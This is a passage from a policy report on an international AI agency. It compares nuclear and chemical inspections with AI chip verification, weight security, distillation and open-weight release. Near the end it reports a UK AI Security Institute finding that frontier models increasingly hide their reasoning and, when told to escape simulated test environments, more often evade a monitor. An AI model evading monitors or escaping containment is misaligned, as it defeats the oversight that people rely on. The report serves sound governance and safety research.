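Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement. They describe a path to it that could begin with a joint declaration by the United States and China, research on verification and limited disclosures about chips. The two countries would later notify each other before large training runs and test ways of monitoring data centres. The incident-notification deal that they were discussing in September 2026 would fit among the early steps, but it would not give either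 side practice in counting the other's chips.

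## What inspections in Iran, Syria and Russia suggest for an AI agency

Governments have never inspected one another's AI chips, but they have let foreign inspectors into nuclear sites and chemical plants for decades. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, used this experience to ask whether the IAEA would be a good model for AI. Wasil studied how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, responded when Iran, Syria and Russia appeared to break their commitments.

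Inspections can fail because inspectors miss a violation (detection), the government does not let them in (access), or other countries do not act on what they find (enforcement).

Wasil chose cases where something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often inspections fail. OPCW members have declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons (Arias, 2025, *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*), and by 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

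### Iran's nuclear programme before the attacks

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, which committed it to forgo nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Inspectors still missed a secret programme that Iran started in the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, and the IAEA then inspected Iran and found it in violation.

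The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, so in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal in which Iran agreed to cut back its programme and accept extensive inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions in return.

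Enforcement worked in those years because none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed it. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. It argued, among other things, that the inspections were too weak, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors also detected traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work is entirely peaceful. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

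On 12 June Iran told the Agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a campaign the United States later joined. Seventeen months afterwards, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

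Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency later in June 2025, under a law its parliament had passed. Iran cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

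*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. They had not entered any of the bombed sites since the June 2025 attacks.

The most worrying gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so the stock holds enough for around ten. Inspectors knew where this uranium was before the attacks, but they have since lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that shows the material is still in place.

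Iran blames its attackers for this. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the two wars had made safe access "materially impossible", and that international law lets a state suspend obligations it can no longer perform. He added that the Agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of even one gram of material.

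The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or safety reason still prevented inspections, and that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Their statement, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), also stressed that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. Both that and Najafi's claim about the single gram can be true, because inspectors who cannot enter a site can neither find a diversion nor rule one out.

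Iran also worries about leaks. It complained to the Agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while under threat* (2026). In November the Agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for returning inspectors, while Iran said it could not discuss monitoring under the threat of further attacks.

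The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, about 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. Russia and China voted against doing so. Eight days later they vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but the Assembly cannot overturn a veto.

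### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It promised to declare and give up all its chemical weapons, and international teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during the civil war.

But Syria had not declared everything. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The Syrian government had refused to cooperate, so the investigators established the violation without access to the air base the aircraft had flown from, relying on witnesses, samples, munition fragments and satellite images.

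OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights and other privileges in 2021. Wasil explains that tougher measures had to go through the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the old programme, far more than Syria had declared.

Russia once had the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed it. In 2024, according to Wasil, the US government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. The United States imposed sanctions, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council but remained a member of the organisation.

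When Wasil wrote, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into Russia. The Convention gives it strong powers to investigate, including inspections at 12 hours' notice, but a member state has to request an investigation. The OPCW helped Ukraine analyse samples, and in November 2024 it reported that some contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. Such technical help does not establish who used the gas.

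### Which nuclear inspection tools would work for AI

An AI agency would have to detect violations without being able to look for uranium particles or traces of sarin. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec listed 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, and looked for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and compute.

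Krawec judged each tool on how technically complex it would be, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be used. Tools that measure radioactivity or nuclear material are the hardest to transfer. The paper discusses three tools in detail, as examples of high, medium and low feasibility.

The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest tool to copy. Software searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and adds new items twice a day. It labels each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then correct the labels and discard items they don't need, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents and records of chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers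 could build it without permission from any government or company.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than required, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add compute use, known cases of misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. But a company can stop volunteering information when it becomes embarrassing.

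Krawec gives a low rating to inventories, in which the operator of a nuclear site lists the form, quantity and location of every item of nuclear material. A data centre could similarly list its chips, memory and networking equipment in a confidential report, but no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings measure how soon somebody could adopt a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would probably miss a secret military data centre, while a compulsory inventory could give inspectors good evidence of missing chips. They would use the same calculation as for uranium:

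missing items = opening stock + arrivals − departures − final count

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 3,000 and ships out 1,000. If inspectors count 21,400 at the end, 600 are missing. Running at 40 per cent of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those 600 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 48 days. This check would be easier than its nuclear equivalent in one respect, because inspectors can count chips exactly but can only measure uranium powder or liquid to within some error.

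Krawec thinks the IAEA's main strength is that analysts compare what a country reports with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources. To hide chips, a government would have to falsify the inventory, mislead the inspectors and keep the purchase out of shipping records. Krawec therefore recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside inspections for AI, and suggests an international research programme on verification as a first step. Krawec takes no position on whether governments should create an IAEA for AI.

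### Getting in and acting on the results

Inspectors could lose access to AI facilities much as they have lost access in Iran, because each inspection needs the host government's cooperation even after it has signed a treaty. Automatic monitoring would help when a war makes travel dangerous, but a government could disconnect it.

Iran's worry about leaks would be more justified in a data centre, where an inspector might learn something that a rival company could use within weeks. Governments might also hesitate to declare where their chips are. MIRI's draft treaty would allow members to attack a data centre in some circumstances, and a country that expected an attack could see the register of chips as a list of targets.

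An AI agency would also find it harder to make up for an interruption in inspections. If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can look for the enriched uranium, weigh it and work out how much is missing. Inspectors shut out of a data centre by a government for three months could recount the chips afterwards, but the count would not show whether someone had trained a forbidden model in the meantime. To find that out, they would need records from the chips that the operator could not have altered.

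Enforcement would probably be weaker for AI than it has been for Iran or Syria. The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, can each veto Security Council action themselves, while Iran and Syria had to rely on friendly countries to do so. The closest precedent is therefore Russia, which is also a permanent member. The countries that accused it could impose their own sanctions but could not get the Council to act.

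An AI agency would also need to act quickly. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 12 days, so it could have completed about 37 of them in that time, one after another. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the Board had waited to give Iran more chances to cooperate. Waiting is sensible when inspectors might still recover a uranium stockpile, but not when the violation is a training run that could finish in days.

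An AI agency might have an advantage against a smaller country, because the few suppliers of advanced chips could stop selling to a violator without waiting for the Security Council, as in Belfield's chip treaty. But the violator would keep the chips it already had.

### Why copied models would be harder to control

The nuclear comparison fits large chip clusters much better than finished models, whether the problem is detection, access or enforcement.

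| Possible failure | A large chip cluster | A copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellite images, power lines and sales records can reveal it | A copy can sit on an ordinary storage drive |
| Access | Inspectors know which building to ask to enter | Inspectors may not know which country to visit |
| Enforcement | A government can switch off or remove the chips | Deleting one copy leaves the others |

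Chemical inspectors face a milder version of this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention is based on the assumption that controlling toxic chemicals, their ingredients and the factories that make them is enough to prevent misuse, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*. With AI, some of the danger comes from algorithms, data and models. But anyone who uses a model to design a nerve agent still has to make the chemical, which gives inspectors something to find, whereas using a model to help with a cyberattack requires no factory.

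An agency would therefore be most likely to catch a violation before or during training. Afterwards, it could still monitor the big data centres that run a model for millions of users, but it would be unlikely to find every copy of the model.

### The value of an agency that can only report

Wasil argues that verification is useful even without the power to enforce it, because inspectors from many countries give governments information from a source they all trust, which they could not easily get otherwise. The IAEA's findings in the 2000s helped persuade the Security Council to act on Iran, even though the Agency could not compel anyone. In Syria, the OPCW's findings gave its members grounds to suspend the government's privileges while Russia was blocking action in the Security Council.

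Inspectors can also use reports to warn governments that they have found nothing because they cannot get in. The whole IAEA Board knows that the Agency has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, when it lost track, and how much there was. Without earlier inspections, governments would have had only the rival claims of Iran and its enemies.

Some of the IAEA's work also does not depend on inspections. When the second war began, the agency immediately turned to possible radiological emergencies, according to the IAEA (2026). Wasil suggests that an AI agency could similarly keep crisis communication channels working and check that developers have emergency plans. A government that refused inspections might still accept this safety work.

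Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, belongs to the Elders, a group of former leaders. According to *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, the group has called for an international AI safety body since May 2023.

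The OPCW's record under Üzümcü gives reasons for both hope and caution. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013 and helped remove most of Syria's declared chemicals the following year, but Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. The IAEA and the World Health Organization are also very different precedents. The IAEA sends inspectors to check what governments declare, while the WHO relies largely on governments to report outbreaks and let its experts in.

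Wasil does not expect countries to comply with an AI agreement forever. He says agreements go through decades of fairly good compliance and periods of friction. In his view, an AI agreement would only need to last until researchers learn how to build very capable AI safely, perhaps in a joint international laboratory. Nobody knows how long that would take, but Wasil mentions 10, 30 or 50 years as possibilities.

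An agency that could only report would be useful if it gave other countries enough warning to respond. If inspectors told the United States that China had started a forbidden training run, or the reverse, the government they warned could demand an explanation, cut off trade or stop observing the limit itself. The threat of losing the agreement might deter both from cheating. But if one cheated anyway, the other would most likely respond by restarting the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

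## Who would protect model weights from theft

An international agency probably could not track down a stolen model once copies had spread, so it would have to help prevent the theft. Few proposals explain how. OpenAI proposed an agency in 2023 with authority over "levels of security" but did not describe those levels, and most later plans leave protecting the weights to companies and national governments.

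### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work by an expert team, but someone who copies the finished weights gets the result without any of that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that whoever has the weights can use and alter the model without its developer's oversight and remove its protections against misuse. A company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents, but it cannot cut off someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines.

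A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, take a lot of effort to produce, but the file that holds them is small by comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one storage drive.

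Running such a model is harder. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 35 of them just to hold the 2,800 gigabytes of weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number to 18, which is still more than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep without monitoring. A good register of chips would therefore make a stolen model of this size less useful to a small group, but would make little difference to a government.

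Weights are also easier to guard than most of a company's other secrets, because the company can keep them in a few places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of which an engineer can give away in a short conversation. A rival who learned a company's methods would still need the chips to train a model, whereas a thief with the weights could start using the model immediately.

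People in the field usually describe a company's defences using five security levels from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced governments, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at the fifth level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

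### Who guards the weights now

AI companies provide most of the protection for model weights. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, records who uses them, requires more than one person to approve access and screens its staff. Outside auditors check its controls, and it has a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Banks and insurers can earn the same certificate, so a foreign government could not use it to judge whether OpenAI's weights could withstand an attack by a state.

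OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or staff, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But developers choose their own methods. The bill did not prescribe any particular standard, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the law passed.

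The bill's reporting rule was also narrow. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it resulted in death or injury, because legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. If a spy copied a model and used it quietly, the company might never have to report the theft.

The European Union's Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the buildings that house them, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate level depends on a specified "Security Goal". Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, according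 to the law firm BCLP.

National security agencies help by warning companies about threats. Hendrycks and colleagues think the agencies could do much more, because they know a great deal about how foreign spies operate but seldom share it with private firms. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to let companies check job applicants more thoroughly.

No international body has a regular role in protecting model weights. For its projects abroad, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval, and that it works with the US officials who oversee export controls. A foreign inspector would therefore need the company's consent and probably the US government's too.

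### Four jobs for an international body

An international body could write a minimum standard for protecting weights, assess whether companies meet it, pass on warnings about threats, or hold weights itself.

| Job | What the body would need | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Write a minimum standard | General knowledge of good defences | The EU's Code of Practice |
| Assess compliance | Details of the defences at each site | Private auditors |
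| Share threat warnings | Prompt reports from companies and governments | Warnings from national security agencies |
| Hold weights | The weights, and a very secure building | The IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel |

Writing a standard would be easiest, since others have already produced drafts. The experts who led the work on the EU's safety and security rules called them a possible "starting point for global standards" in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thinks the rules may indicate what other countries will come to expect of frontier developers.

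A much stricter draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), covers the fifth RAND level. It cites National Security Agency (NSA) documents and US government standards for rooms that hold classified information. These are sensible sources of advice on keeping out spies, but a Chinese company might be reluctant to build its defences to American intelligence specifications. An international body could write a version that did not come from any one government.

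The standard would have to be specific enough to check, but not so detailed that it helps thieves. For example, it might require that no single employee can copy the weights, and let each company decide how to ensure this.

Assessing compliance would require much more access. Under the certification scheme Trager and colleagues proposed, an international body would judge national regulators, and the regulators would examine the companies. The body could also send its own assessors, who would learn more but be harder for companies to accept.

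Warnings could be useful even to countries that refused visits. If a company in Seoul discovered that a criminal group was trying to steal its weights, a company in Paris might be the next target. The EU's five-day deadline would be rather slow, though companies could send a short warning first and a full report later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest copying an American programme through which energy companies and the government share information about cyber threats, and running the new version through national AI safety institutes.

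The warning service would need human experts. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, has an AI-generated summary that treats an American accusation as established fact. The OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. A government that received a similar warning about its own companies would probably stop trusting the service.

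Holding weights would be the most ambitious of the four jobs. Governments might want the agency to do this if they built models in a joint laboratory or if it kept copies for testing. The IAEA offers a limited precedent, because it must guard any nuclear material in its possession and owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. But a thief would have to enrich that uranium further to make a bomb, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. Guards would also notice missing uranium, but they might not notice that someone had copied the weights.

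### Brundage's inspectors

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would have an international body assess security on site. His 2025 essay, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, describes an agency with two main qualities, access and credibility.

The agency would have access to enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would visit them to check that no chips were going missing and no model weights were leaving. They would also audit the AI systems in the largest data centres against safety and security standards.

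To be credible, the agency would need technical experts, a highly international staff and a reputation for caring only about the facts. Brundage thinks governments could agree on some basic rules because nearly everyone wants to prevent certain outcomes, such as an AI system that escapes control or makes biological weapons easy to produce. Each country would then know that its rivals were taking at least minimal precautions, and might feel less pressure to abandon its own.

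Inspectors would find it much harder to check weights than chips, because counting would not reveal that weights had been copied. They could examine access records and locks and conclude that a theft would have been difficult, but they could not prove that nobody had made a copy, particularly if the thief worked for the company or government that kept the records.

Inspections could also come too late to stop a theft, because inspectors might visit only a few times a year and somebody could copy a file in much less than a day. Brundage raises a related problem with "breakout time", the nuclear term for how long a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to. He thinks the equivalent for some dangerous changes in AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he is not sure. An agency could use permanent monitoring, but the monitoring equipment would also need protection from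 hackers.

Brundage acknowledges that keeping track of the ten largest data centres would be much easier than keeping track of the top 100 or 1,000. This is a bigger problem for protecting weights than for checking training, because a company needs a huge site to train a frontier model but may then run it at dozens of smaller ones, and a thief could steal the weights from any of them. The agency might therefore have to require companies to keep their most dangerous models at a few inspected sites, which would make the models slower or more expensive to use.

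He also warns that negotiators might agree only on rules against the most extreme risks. A weak security standard could do some harm if governments mistook it for a strong one. For example, a company could pass an inspection because it was well protected against criminals, and a foreign government might wrongly conclude that it was also safe from spies.

### Leaving protection to states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) give national governments the main responsibility for protecting model weights. They treat this as a matter of national security, like protecting weapons designs.

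Companies would give access to model weights only to the few people who need it and watch for disloyal staff. Governments would require tests of companies' defences and share intelligence with them. International agreements would have the narrower purpose of stopping developers from publishing models with especially dangerous abilities.

The three want defences good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons, but they consider it "implausible" to keep out a superpower. Trying could take years and would force companies to dismiss many of their best researchers, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Many of those dismissed would presumably take their skills to a rival, and the researchers who remained would have to move somewhere isolated.

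*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States and China already deter each other from a reckless race to superintelligence, because either could sabotage the other's project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This deterrence works only if both sides remain vulnerable, which is another reason not to aim for perfect security. If an international agency helped every company reach RAND's fifth security level, it would protect models from theft but might also make a dangerous project harder to stop.

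Brundage's agency would let governments learn about each other's projects from neutral inspectors, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on spies. They still see a use for inspections, which could show that a data centre was only serving customers and so was not worth attacking. But their plan depends on governments judging correctly when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to sabotage, and a mistake could start a larger conflict.

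Their distinction between terrorists and superpowers is still useful for designing an agency. Nearly every government wants to keep terrorists away from frontier models, so a standard with that aim would have a good chance of support. A standard meant to keep out the NSA or its Chinese counterpart would need approval from the governments those agencies serve.

### Why other countries might want a say

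The main argument for treating the security of model weights as more than a national matter is that a theft in one country can endanger people in others. If criminals steal a model from a laboratory in Toronto, they can use it against a hospital in Brazil, even though Brazil had no say in how the laboratory guarded the model.

One company with weak security can account for most of the risk that a dangerous model is stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having one stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If nine of the companies then reduce their risk to 0.2 per cent and the tenth does nothing, the overall chance falls to just under 4 per cent, and the tenth company accounts for more than half of it. Bringing that company up to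 the others' standard would reduce the overall chance by about as much as eliminating the risk at the other nine.

Governments might also need proof that a rival's models are secure before they accept limits of their own. A country that had promised not to train large models could steal one instead, and inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would find nothing. A government could also give a model to an ally, in breach of an agreement, and claim that somebody had stolen it. That excuse would be harder to make if an agency had recently certified the developer's defences as excellent.

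After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme, a precedent for helping a rival with its security. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the programme as a reason for Washington to urge China to safeguard its AI chips, and the same reasoning applies to weights. However, the two governments made that arrangement directly, so it shows that rivals can cooperate on security, but not that they need an international agency to do it.

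### Why an assessor is also a risk

As with nuclear sites, an assessor's report on a company's weak points would be useful to a thief, and an international agency's members would include the governments most likely to steal model weights. RAND's top security levels are meant to defend against powerful governments, and those governments would expect seats on the agency's board and jobs for their citizens. Brundage wants a highly international staff so that every country trusts the findings, but a company's security team would see that staff as a danger.

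One solution would be for national assessors to inspect the companies in their own country, while the international body checked only the assessors' methods and qualifications. No foreigner would see the companies' weak points, but the United States would have to trust China's findings about Chinese companies, and vice versa. This would be enough for a safety-minded government that wanted to learn good practice, but not nearly enough for one that suspected its rival of lying.

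Hendrycks and colleagues, like Scher, suggest that AI systems could do some inspections and report only whether the operator was complying with the rules. They have in mind checks on whether a company is building a forbidden model. If an AI system assessed security instead, other governments would learn from even a verdict of "fail" which company was easiest to steal from. The company might have to receive the verdict first and be given time to fix the fault.

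A shared store of weights would be dangerous because thieves could take five companies' models in one successful break-in, when they would normally need five. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly object to a single national project to build superintelligence because satellites could easily observe it and rivals could attack it. Testing models on the companies' own computers, as with Hassabis's standards body, would reduce the danger.

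Setting security standards and issuing threat warnings look like the most realistic jobs for an international body, because neither requires a list of each company's weaknesses. They would improve security generally but would give rivals little proof that any particular company is secure.

### Learning from a model's answers

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a competitor from learning from the answers a model's customers receive. In distillation, developers train another model, usually a smaller one, on a strong model's answers, without needing the strong model's weights.

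On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the campaigns had begun in late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

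Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also warned American developers to protect their work. But companies sell their models' answers, so they cannot withhold them as they can the weights.

Distillation also differs from theft in law and in what the copier gets. It is not illegal and is common in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict distillation aimed at building a competitor. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires computing power. In one published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to help further train an Alibaba model.

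At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

They may also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

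Military uses may worry governments more than commercial ones. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which is based on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Inspecting the American companies' data centres for missing weights would not have detected this use of outputs.

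An international body could help governments agree on when distillation becomes abuse, but that would be more like settling a trade dispute than protecting model weights from theft. The body would have to decide how many of a model's answers a customer may reuse and for what purpose. Its members would include countries whose companies gain from distillation and others whose companies lose.

### When the developer gives the weights away

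Security rules cannot protect a model's weights once its developer has published them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. Anyone with enough chips can now run the model independently.

It has become harder to argue that published models are too weak for this to matter much. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. He noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier before. Moonshot AI also reported, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, that the model matched or approached the strongest closed models on tests of coding and other work.

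Someone who wants a capable model for ordinary purposes therefore has less reason to steal one. Protection still matters for models that companies consider too dangerous to release, and for those with abilities that no public model has. An international standard could focus on these models, leaving fewer sites to assess.

Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so they may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

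Open release also creates a gap in rules about theft. California's law, for example, covers only unreleased weights. A developer that finds strict security too expensive could avoid it by publishing the model. To close this gap, an international standard would need a rule about which models developers may publish.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree to ban the public release of models above certain levels of ability, such as those as skilled as an expert virologist. They base this on the Biological Weapons Convention. They think releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction might be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower. A superpower would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while terrorists could download a public one.

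Governments could notice a breach of this ban without inspectors, because the weights would be published openly. But they could not undo a release, so someone would have to test each model beforehand and decide whether it was too capable. Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments run such tests. The US government would probably not be satisfied with a Chinese test of Moonshot's next model, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let an American agency decide what Moonshot may publish.

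## The renaming of national AI safety institutes in 2025

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in 2025 each government removed "safety" from its institute's name. Companies let these institutes test models before release, but they do not give any UN body that access. An international AI agency would probably start from the institutes' methods and staff, so it matters whether the renaming changed what the testers look for and with whom they can share their findings.

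### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The previous government had launched it with a promise to study every kind of AI risk, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. The renamed institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the technology department dealt with those subjects elsewhere.

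The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and test open and closed models from any country.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the promise of 2023, at least on bias and misinformation. But Kyle was right that work on dangerous models would continue. He reminded Parliament that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Addressing risks from the models themselves is a safety function, even if it is now called security.

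The institute's later work supports him, because it addresses risks that can arise without a criminal or a spy. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Canada's AI safety institute among its partners. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

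AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that such uses carry their own security risks. The government said more narrowly that the partnership was meant to assess the risks of frontier AI. Still, a tester might find it awkward to publish a serious fault in a model that the armed forces had just bought.

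### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and coordinate with other countries. It was concerned with risks to individual rights and public safety as well as national security.

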